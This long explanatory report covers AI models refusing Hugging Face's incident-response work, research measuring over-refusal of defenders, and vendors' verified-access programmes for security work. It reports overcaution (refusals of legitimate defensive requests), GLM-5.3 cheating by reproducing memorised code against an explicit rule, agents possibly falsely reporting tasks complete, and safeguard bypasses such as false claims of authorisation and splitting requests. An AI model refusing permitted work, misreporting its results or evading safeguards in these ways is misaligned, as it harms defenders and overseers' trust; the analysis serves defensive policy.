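Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the July intrusion with hosted models, but they refused much of the work. The team had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code because those were the evidence. Hugging Face says the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team instead did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

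### The refusals in July

Hugging Face didn't name the hosted models at first, but its reconstruction of 27 July identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted by Forlini). According to noze, their safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit (working out what it does) the same as launching one. The first disclosure uses the plural "providers", so Hugging Face may have tried other companies' models too, but these accounts name only Anthropic's.

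Anthropic had recently made its safeguards stricter. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), the US government used export controls in June to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. When Anthropic released the models again on 30 June, it said it had deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that were probably harmless. The Stack quotes Anthropic's explanation that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

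The attack began nine days later, on 9 July. A log full of attack commands doesn't look clearly safe, so the refusals were probably a foreseeable result of this policy. But Hugging Face doesn't say whether the classifiers or the models' own trained refusals stopped its requests.

Security staff had similar trouble in June. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, found that Fable 5 switched routine incident response and forensic tasks to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to a CSO story on longform.social. Anthropic said such switches, which it calls fallbacks, happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both statements can be true, because if security work made up 2% of sessions, the classifier could reroute every security session and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

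Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Hugging Face's complaint. On 30 July, it responded to the incident by posting a review of its own cybersecurity tests. A week later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This suggests a provider can remove many false alarms when it decides to, but the update didn't cover cybersecurity.

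OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, was the company that did make a change, announcing on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic already had its own programme, the Cyber Verification Program, which Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, dates to the release of Opus 4.7 in April. It isn't clear from public accounts whether Hugging Face had applied. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. That is too strong, given Anthropic's programme, but Kelley has a point about emergencies, because a company that first applies during an intrusion may have to wait for approval while the intruder keeps working.

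The refusals slowed Hugging Face's response. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) attributes the delay to the switch to GLM-5.2, but no public account gives its length. Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion on 13 July and was describing the results of its analysis by 16 July, so the delay must have been shorter than three days. It came too late to help the intruders over the weekend, but it could have slowed the search for stolen credentials.

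### Why a request doesn't identify its sender

An analyst who finds a malicious program may ask a model how the program survives a restart in order to remove it, and someone writing malware may ask the same question to copy the method. The two requests can be worded identically, and the model can't tell them apart from the text alone.

Models react to the stated purpose of a request, but attackers can lie about their purpose, so a safeguard that relies on it mostly catches attackers who admit what they are doing. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) wrote two requests for the same actions in a company's cloud storage, with different introductions. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other.

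Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content instead. They rate a request on five properties: how much of an attack the model would perform, how harmful that attack could be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. For example, scanning private code for security flaws contributes little to an attack. The model would perform more of the attack if the user also wanted a working exploit for each flaw, and almost all of it if the model also had to find targets and attack them.

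This helps a developer decide which kinds of request are too dangerous to answer for the public. It can't distinguish between two people who send the same request, and Linder and colleagues accept that a request alone isn't reliable evidence of intent. An attacker can also divide the work into small requests that each score low, as the operators did in the espionage case Anthropic reported.

Attackers can claim to be authorised just as easily as defenders can. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that Cisco's threat researchers examined real prompts from attackers and found little technical trickery. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. If developers train models to distrust such claims, the models will also block honest defenders who make them. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the conversation,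 such as a verified employer or proof that the user is responsible for the system in question, and trusted-access programmes exist to collect it.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how often models refuse defenders. It uses 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests.

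Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rate also varied greatly with the task:

- system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them: 43.8%
- malware analysis: 34.3%
- vulnerability assessment: 22.7%
- incident response: 18.9%
- log analysis: 0%

Campbell and colleagues explain the last figure by noting that the students' questions about logs shared little vocabulary with attacks. Hugging Face was also analysing logs when models refused its requests, but its log consisted largely of attack commands, so its requests probably had more in common with malware analysis.

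Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But the safeguards were doing more than matching words. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from the presence of such words and claims of authorisation, they did little better than chance. They did much better using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning. The models apparently learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, and much defensive work involves such requests.

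Claims of authorisation didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being on the defending team or in an approved competition, but only 11.6% of requests without such a claim. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when the task was sensitive, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, the researchers reworded requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because they reworded requests that a model had already refused, and a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

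In the paper, models refused half of the requests that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the published percentages imply that only about ten of the 2,390 conversations contained both.

These results conflict with the Cisco finding that attackers succeed by claiming permission. The difference may come from the models, since all three in the competition study date from 2024, or from the setting, since Cisco studied coding agents and tools. Either way, an unverified claim of permission is a poor way to tell defenders from attackers.

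The 12.2% includes answers that deflected the question or gave only generic advice, as well as outright refusals. Campbell and colleagues identified all of these automatically by their wording. Hugging Face reported that newer models refused "a large part" of its requests, which suggests a much higher rate when the evidence comes from a real attack. No comparable measurements for Opus and Fable appear to be public. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse, which would give each team a rate for its own work.

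A refusal does more damage when an agent receives it than when a student does, because a student can rephrase the question or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may instead report the task as complete while the system is still exposed. An agent's standing instructions also often include a statement that it has authority to analyse threats, and such statements were associated with more refusals in this study. The researchers didn't test agents, so this is a prediction, but a company can check for it by counting refusals in the agent's records.

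### When blocking is the right decision

A provider that can't identify senders has to choose one policy for everybody who sends a certain kind of request. Suppose that helping an attacker costs 100 times as much as blocking a defender, and count the cost of blocking one defender as 1. If *m* is the probability that the sender is malicious, answering has an expected cost of 100 × *m*, and blocking has an expected cost of 1 − *m*. Blocking is the better choice if:

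100 × *m* > 1 − *m*, which means *m* > 1/101, or about 1%

Now suppose 5% of senders are malicious. The provider should block the request, even though 95% of the people it blocks are defenders.

Verification changes this by lowering *m*. If 10,000 senders include 9,500 defenders and 500 attackers, a check that passes 90% of defenders and 2% of attackers lets through 8,550 defenders and 10 attackers. Only about 0.12% of those who pass are malicious, so the provider should answer them. If the check instead passes 20% of attackers, 100 attackers get through and the malicious share is about 1.16%. That is just above the threshold, so the provider should block requests from this group.

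| Policy for 10,000 senders | Attackers helped | Defenders blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 500 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Answer those who pass, if 2% of attackers pass | 10 | 950 | 1,950 |
| Answer those who pass, if 20% of attackers pass | 100 | 950 | 10,950 |

The check stops being worthwhile once about 17% of attackers pass it. With these numbers, any check is worthwhile only if defenders are at least 5.3 times as likely as attackers to pass. A typed claim of authorisation fails this requirement because attackers can type it as easily as defenders can.

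All these numbers are invented. The ratio of 100 matters most, and it should vary with the request. If helping an attacker were only 10 times as harmful as blocking a defender, as it might be for an explanation of an old and well-known malicious program, the threshold would be about 9%, and the provider could answer everyone without a check. At a ratio of 1,000, which might suit a request to build a new exploit, the threshold would be about 0.1%, and even the group that passed the stricter check would be slightly too risky. This is a reason to give verified users more help with some tasks but still refuse others or require a stricter check for them.

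The ratio also depends on what blocked attackers do next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued after the Hugging Face disclosure that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, a refusal prevents little harm. Models without guardrails are easy to find. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 of them on Hugging Face, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, though most of those downloads may have been unrelated to attacks.

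But the argument also applies to defenders. If a blocked defender can easily switch to an open-weight model, blocking that defender also does less harm, and the ratio may hardly change. Sacks's argument is strongest if attackers can switch more easily than defenders. Bianco thinks they can, because attackers may pick any model that doesn't refuse, while most security teams depend on a hosted service.

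Hugging Face wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. This position is consistent with its experience, because a safeguard can be right on average and still be badly wrong for a particular company investigating a real intrusion.

Verification can't reach every such company because, as ORF Middle East points out, nobody compiling a list of approved organisations can know who will be attacked next. Approval doesn't guarantee an answer either. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), security professionals complain that even verified users may get a full answer to a request one day, a shortened one the next, and a refusal on another. This evidence is anecdotal, but unpredictable refusals are a serious problem in an emergency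 because a team can't plan around them.

### An open-weight model as a fallback

Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model that runs on their own machines and test it before an incident happens. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code, or their account flagged, in the middle of an incident. The advice is also in Hugging Face's commercial interest.

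Confidentiality is a separate reason to run models locally. Hugging Face's log referred to working credentials, and using GLM-5.2 kept them on its own systems. Some companies would keep such work in house even if hosted models never refused. InternetUA reports that Crowdfense uses hosted models mainly for reverse engineering but uses local ones to look for new software flaws, because an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

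The main obstacle is hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Stored at 16 bits each, they would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Hugging Face used a compressed version with about 4 bits per parameter, which reduces this to roughly 370 gigabytes. Running that version still takes several high-end processors, and compression may make a model less accurate. Renting machines avoids the purchase but sends the evidence outside the organisation, and somebody still has to know how to set everything up.

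Bianco doubts that most organisations could have switched as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business includes running such models. Bianco also thinks it is unrealistic for most security teams to build and run a frontier-class model themselves. A smaller model would be easier to run, but in the DiagChain results, smaller models often failed to use evidence they had already found.

Lower capability is becoming a weaker objection to using open models, at least for teams that can run the largest ones. GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of building exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos. On a harder test, the rates were 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos. These tests measure attack skills,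 so they don't establish that GLM-5.3 is equally good at reconstructing an intrusion.

An open-weight model may also refuse requests. The original GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware, but its refusal rate fell to 6% after Anthropic modified the model to remove its trained refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but acknowledge that the model can also benefit defenders.

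When the security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks, the model refused none and completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. A model that ignores such a rule might also ignore an instruction to leave evidence unchanged. Irregular advises companies to test how well a model keeps to its restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

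A team can do much of this testing with an old incident whose outcome it knows. It can give the model the logs from that incident, count the refusals, and compare the model's timeline with the established one. Using read-only copies of the logs would prevent the model from damaging evidence, even if it ignored instructions.

Some companies will also worry that GLM's developer, Z.ai, is based in Beijing. Running the model locally keeps the evidence away from Z.ai, and GLM-5.2's MIT licence permits broad use. The model could still have hidden flaws in its behaviour, which nobody can rule out by inspecting its 744 billion parameters. Limiting its permissions and network access reduces the harm such a flaw could do.

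*Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. A company that depends on GLM as its only fallback could lose the right to use it, so it would be sensible for the company to test a second model and apply for verified access to a hosted one.

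## Who is approved, for what work and on what evidence

A company that wants verified access to a hosted model must choose a programme and then a tier within it, each with its own permitted work and entry conditions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes were quite different at first but are now similar. Both have a broad tier for defensive work, which individuals can join, and a narrower one for simulated attacks, which accepts only organisations. Anthropic also has a third tier for a few organisations that test critical systems.

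### From pilots to tiers

OpenAI opened a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the pilot as a response to the ambiguity of dual-use requests. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while teams that wanted a less restricted model needed an invitation.

In April OpenAI added more tiers and announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls it impractical and inappropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and promises clear, objective criteria instead. Individuals applied online and companies went through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The highest tiers received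 GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor.

At first, Anthropic chose the participants itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It didn't plan to release the model to the public. In a footnote, Anthropic promised a separate Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose work would be interrupted by the safeguards on other models. In June it added 150 organisations to Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*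 (2026).

For most of the summer, a security team that applied to Anthropic could get looser safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos because, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from users who can give the model instructions directly. A user who receives only a finished patch has far less opportunity to misuse the model. In August Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without prompting the model directly, and announced that direct access would follow.

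OpenAI reorganised its programme on 10 August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two days later it launched a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends engineers as well as models to organisations that protect equipment such as power grids and water systems (Anthropic, 2026).

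### Google and Microsoft

Google has a comparable programme, although it is harder for outsiders to join. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot to give governments and trusted partners a cybersecurity model. The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it has more than 650 partners and prioritises governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others depend on.

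Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant organisation's security history and ethical record. Organisations apply through the team that manages their Google Cloud account, and independent researchers have no obvious way to apply. Members may give access only to their internal security, incident response and penetration-testing teams. Permitted work includes malware analysis and authorised simulations of attacks.

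Microsoft controls access to its first in-house security model through a product. It unveiled the model on 27 July, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* limits the model to "verified defenders" who use it through MDASH, a system that finds and helps fix vulnerabilities, but it doesn't explain how Microsoft verifies them. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, emphasise the product's own restrictions, such as test environments without internet access. As with Anthropic's code scanner, the company can worry less about who its customers are if the product does only one job, but the customers can't use it for other work, such as reconstructing an intrusion.

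### Anthropic's three tiers

Anyone can use Anthropic's public models for much security work without approval, including reviewing code, patching known flaws and triaging alerts. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers for work that the public models' safeguards tend to block.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Companies, universities, government bodies and charities can apply on behalf of their security staff, and individual researchers and open-source maintainers can also apply. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users per organisation.

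Red Team Access adds penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and the development of exploits and other attack tools. A red team is a group that imitates an attacker to test an organisation's defences. Only organisations can apply, and up to 75 people in each may use the tier. The tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

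Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems whose failure could endanger many people or disrupt markets, such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. The limit is 25 people. An applicant has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and describe the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Members of Glasswing moved into this tier and kept the models they already had without a new review.

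Some activity remains off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

All but the last of these bans apply whatever reason the user gives, so they are harder to get around with a false story.

All applicants describe their security work and verify their identity, and organisations attest that they meet certain account-security requirements. Red Team Access requires more evidence, which depends on the kind of applicant:

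- An in-house red team proves that its organisation has an established security programme, for example with an independent audit certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. (A bug bounty rewards outsiders who report flaws.) The team also names its leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provides certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
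- A government red team gives the same information about its people and its tests, but doesn't have to document a wider security programme.
- A security firm needs just one item in its own name. It can be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding one.
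- A smaller testing firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, compared with a general target of seven business days in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing reviews. Specialized Access has no target. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it, and anyone turned down can reapply after seven days.

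Providing the listed evidence doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic also considers whether the applicant's main business is defence and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI divides the work in much the same way, but doesn't publish a comparable list of evidence. Its Blue tier, which it recommends as the starting point for most security teams, covers incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, vulnerability checks and patch testing. The Red tier covers penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research, and is the only tier with access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models. The most powerful of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

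Individuals, companies and governments each have their own application form. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) appeared to offer both the Blue and Red tiers to individuals in August. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few have Red access as an exception. An organisation applies once for both the API and the ChatGPT and Codex apps. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it.

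OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security abilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. For Red, it requires "stronger verification" but doesn't list the documents. It bases decisions on identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last factor is hard to reconcile with the April promise of objective criteria, because it requires a judgement about whose work is important. A small firm can estimate its chances with Anthropic from Anthropic's list, but it would have to apply to OpenAI to learn whether it qualifies there.

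| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Evidence | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Identity or business check, description of work | 2 days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | The same, plus proof of testing experience or standing | 2 weeks, currently longer |
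| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attacks on critical systems, with permission | Organisations | 25 | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities and patches | Organisations and individuals | None stated | Identity check for individuals; details of the organisation and its work | None stated |
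| Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Organisations | None stated | "Stronger verification", with no public list | None stated |

Both companies restrict users to systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses is less specific than Anthropic's, but its policy bans any activity with malicious intent or without proper authorisation.

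### What the evidence proves

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical identity document and may also require a live selfie, which makes a stolen passport harder to use. The check shows who an applicant is, but not what they intend to do. It is probably most useful after a provider bans a verified attacker, because the provider is then more likely to recognise that person if they try to open another account. It will also deter some attackers from applying under their own names.

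A business registration shows that a company exists, but not that the applicant works there. Anthropic therefore expects an account on the company's email domain and accepts the application only from an owner or administrator of that account. An attacker could still register a new company and control its email. The one-year minimum for smaller testing firms slows this down, though a patient attacker could wait or buy an older company.

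An offensive security certification shows skill, because the tester had to pass an exam in attacking systems. A criminal could pass the same exam, but the certification still helps to confirm that the applicant does the job they describe. An audit certificate such as ISO/IEC 27001 shows that an outside auditor has examined how the organisation manages security. This gives Anthropic some reason to trust the organisation with access, but an audit doesn't test the honesty of every member of its red team.

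A record of reporting flaws comes closest to showing intent, because the researcher told the owner about flaws they could have exploited or sold. But the record only shows past behaviour, and it may be becoming weaker evidence. Models have made some vulnerabilities much easier to find, so an attacker could use an open-weight model to find a minor flaw, report it and collect a CVE credit. A long record of careful reports is harder to fake than one recent credit, but Anthropic accepts one credit from a security firm.

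Permission to test is the hardest thing to prove in advance because it applies to a particular system at a particular time. A signed contract may allow a tester to attack one of a bank's servers on a given day, while attacking another would be a crime. When a firm applies for a year's access, it hasn't yet signed most of that year's contracts. A redacted contract proves at most that one past client gave permission. An in-house team's confirmation that it approves each test in advance is a promise about future conduct. The list for testing firms doesn't include even that confirmation, although the programme's rules still require permission.

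A customer who uses Claude through a cloud provider already has to prove that they administer their cloud account by running a command in it. Anthropic uses this check to link accounts, but a model provider could require similar proof before its model attacked a particular server. This would work well for a company testing its own machines, but it would be awkward for a firm testing a client's network and would exclude most bug hunters, who don't control the software they study.

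Combining several weak checks can help even if none is enough by itself. In the earlier example, 9,500 defenders and 500 attackers wanted help, and helping an attacker was 100 times as bad as blocking a defender. Suppose 90% of defenders and 30% of attackers would pass an identity check. Used alone, the check would block 950 defenders and let through 150 attackers. Counting each blocked defender as one unit of harm, the total would be 15,950, which is worse than the 9,500 from blocking everyone.

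Suppose the provider also asks for a record of security work, which 60% of defenders and 10% of attackers can produce. If the two checks are independent, only 15 attackers pass both and the total harm falls to 5,870. But 4,370 defenders, almost half, fail at least one check, and many of them would be newcomers or people whose employers don't let them publish. The numbers are invented, and the checks may not be independent, since an attacker who took over a real researcher's account would pass both. Still, this trade-off may be why Anthropic asks for less evidence in the tier where misuse would do less harm.

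### A hospital's security team

A hospital's six security analysts might find a malicious program on a ward computer. They already use Claude to triage alerts, which requires no approval, but the safeguards may block questions about how the program works. Defense Access is the appropriate tier for this work. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and the team doesn't plan to attack any systems.

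An owner of the hospital's Claude account submits one application for the whole organisation. They must provide the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, their own photo identification, and a description of the team's work. The hospital also has to attest to its account security and accept that Anthropic will keep its requests, which may be a problem if those requests contain patients' records.

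Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days, which is quick for a routine application but slow in an emergency. The intruders at Hugging Face had administrator rights for 39 and a half hours, less than a 48-hour wait, so the hospital should apply before it needs the access.

Approval may not change anything until an administrator turns the access on. On an Enterprise plan, the hospital can assign the access to its six analysts. On the cheaper Team plan, it applies to every user, so a receptionist with an account would have the same loosened safeguards as the analysts. If the hospital hires an outside firm for a yearly penetration test, the firm has to apply for its own access.

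The hospital would apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI promised in April to include smaller operators such as hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Blue covers the analysts' work, although it doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Google's programme also prioritises healthcare, but the hospital would need to be a Google Cloud customer.

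### An independent bug hunter

A freelance researcher who looks for flaws in companies' websites can apply to Anthropic as an individual, using a paid plan, a passport and a phone to take a selfie. Anthropic treats independent bug bounty work as internal use as long as the researcher follows the bounty programme's rules and isn't working for a client, so the researcher doesn't need the separate approval for services to customers.

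The researcher also has to describe their work. Help Net Security reports that individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify, although Anthropic doesn't list such a record as a formal requirement for Defense Access. Anthropic recommends links that it can check independently, such as a public bug bounty profile, and warns that a LinkedIn page or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Researchers who have just started can prove their identity with a passport but will have very little work to link to.

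Defense Access lets the researcher check whether a flaw is real, but it doesn't cover exploit development. That requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. This could be a nuisance for researchers, because companies often want a demonstration before they pay for a report, and a demonstration can be close to a working exploit.

Setting up a company might not solve the problem. A one-person firm can't meet the requirement that smaller firms have two certified testers. It might qualify instead with a recent CVE credit in the firm's name, but it would also have to meet the tier's stricter security requirements, and Anthropic could still decide that it isn't really a testing firm.

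OpenAI's process for individuals has more steps. The researcher must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and register a physical security key before the identity check. Completing these steps doesn't guarantee approval. Approved researchers get access to Blue but, again, not to Red.

### A small penetration-testing firm

The third applicant is a four-person firm that tests the networks of local businesses. It has existed for three years and two of its testers hold certifications, but it has no accreditation or CVE credit. It can use the smaller-firm route by providing its registration, a web page describing its services, links to the testers' entries in a certification directory, and a redacted report from a recent job. It also needs an Enterprise or API account, because other plans don't offer Red Team Access.

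The firm's age would matter more than its size. If the same four people had left a larger company to start the firm eight months ago, they would fail the one-year requirement however experienced they were. But they could still qualify by the other route, which has no minimum age, with a single recent CVE credit in the new firm's name. One reported flaw could replace a year of trading, two certifications and proof of a client. That seems too generous given how cheaply models can now find some flaws.

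Anthropic would probably take at least two weeks to decide, and could give the firm Defense Access in the meantime. But approval for Red Team Access covers only work on the firm's own systems. Testing a client's network counts as external use, which the firm can apply for only after joining the programme. The firm has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Clients may receive finished reports that staff have reviewed, but not the model's raw output.

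The target for this second review is about a week, so the firm should expect to wait at least three weeks before using Claude on a client's network. If it also sells incident response, that service needs its own approval. A firm that starts before it is approved would break the programme's terms and could lose its access. The extra review is reasonable, since a testing firm's work is attacking other people's systems, but a client with an urgent problem may instead hire someone who uses an open-weight model.

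At OpenAI, the firm would apply for Daybreak Red, and the rules on client work are less clear. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it also restricts Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to customers or "customer-facing workflows". A tester who runs the model privately and sends the client a report seems to comply with both rules, but a firm whose whole business is client work should confirm this with OpenAI first. OpenAI directs companies that want to build Daybreak into a service for customers to a separate partner programme.

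## What approved users can get a model to do

The safeguard classifier and the model's own trained refusals can each still block an approved user's request. A provider can relax either or both. Relaxing only one makes little difference when the other would still block the request, so some approved users notice hardly any change.

### Ways to loosen a model

The easiest change is to turn off the classifier for approved users. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, has stricter cyber safeguards than its predecessors. According to its system card, they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity, and ChatGPT and Codex users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI removed these outer safeguards for approved users when it launched Daybreak Blue in August. The model itself stayed the same and still refused some requests, such as penetration testing of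 live production systems.

A provider can instead narrow what the classifier blocks. Cycode, a software security company in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, explains that Anthropic divides the activity it blocks into two categories. Work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, stays blocked for everyone. Anthropic can unblock high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, for verified users. The classifier has to distinguish between the two categories, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work.

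A classifier can also flag a request without blocking it. The user gets an answer immediately, and the provider reviews the flag later. This suits a programme with a few well-known members, because the provider can ask them what they were doing. However, an attacker may have finished before anyone reads the flag. OpenAI used a similar observation-only mode in one test of GPT-6 Astra, to see how the model would behave without interruption.

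Glasswing would have suited this arrangement because Anthropic chose the members, but it is unclear whether Anthropic ran it that way. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that the company did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a wider release and knew of no other developer that did. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on limiting who could use the model.

A provider can train a variant of its model to refuse fewer requests, as OpenAI has done with its Cyber models.

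### One model with two names

Anthropic releases the same model under two names, with different safeguards. It first did this in June, with Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) calls Fable 5 "Mythos with a governor installed". Fable 5 passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For two cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much Fable's safeguards hinder defenders.

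Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program now includes Mythos 5.2, even the Defense Access tier that individuals can join. A user's tier adjusts only the cyber safeguards, and those for biology still apply. A security analyst and a biologist who both have approval for Mythos 5.2 can therefore get different answers to the same question.

Approved users can choose Opus 5.5 instead of Mythos, though it is somewhat less capable. On one of the cybersecurity tests, Opus scored 67.6% without safeguards and Mythos scored 76.3%. The same table lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but each company used its own tasks, so that figure is weak evidence of which company's model is better.

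The two companies seem to put their main restriction in different places. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the model itself will presumably do much of the advanced work that Fable's outer safeguards block. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses such work even without its outer safeguards, so OpenAI has to offer a different model to people who need that work done.

Anthropic's approach makes it easier to grant access, but it makes Fable depend more on its outer safeguards. This is a serious weakness if someone finds a way around them, as reportedly happened with Fable 5 in June. With OpenAI's approach, an attacker who gets past the classifier still has to overcome the model's refusals. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have published refusal rates for Mythos 5.2 on advanced requests, so the difference between the two approaches may be smaller than it looks.

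### OpenAI's Cyber models

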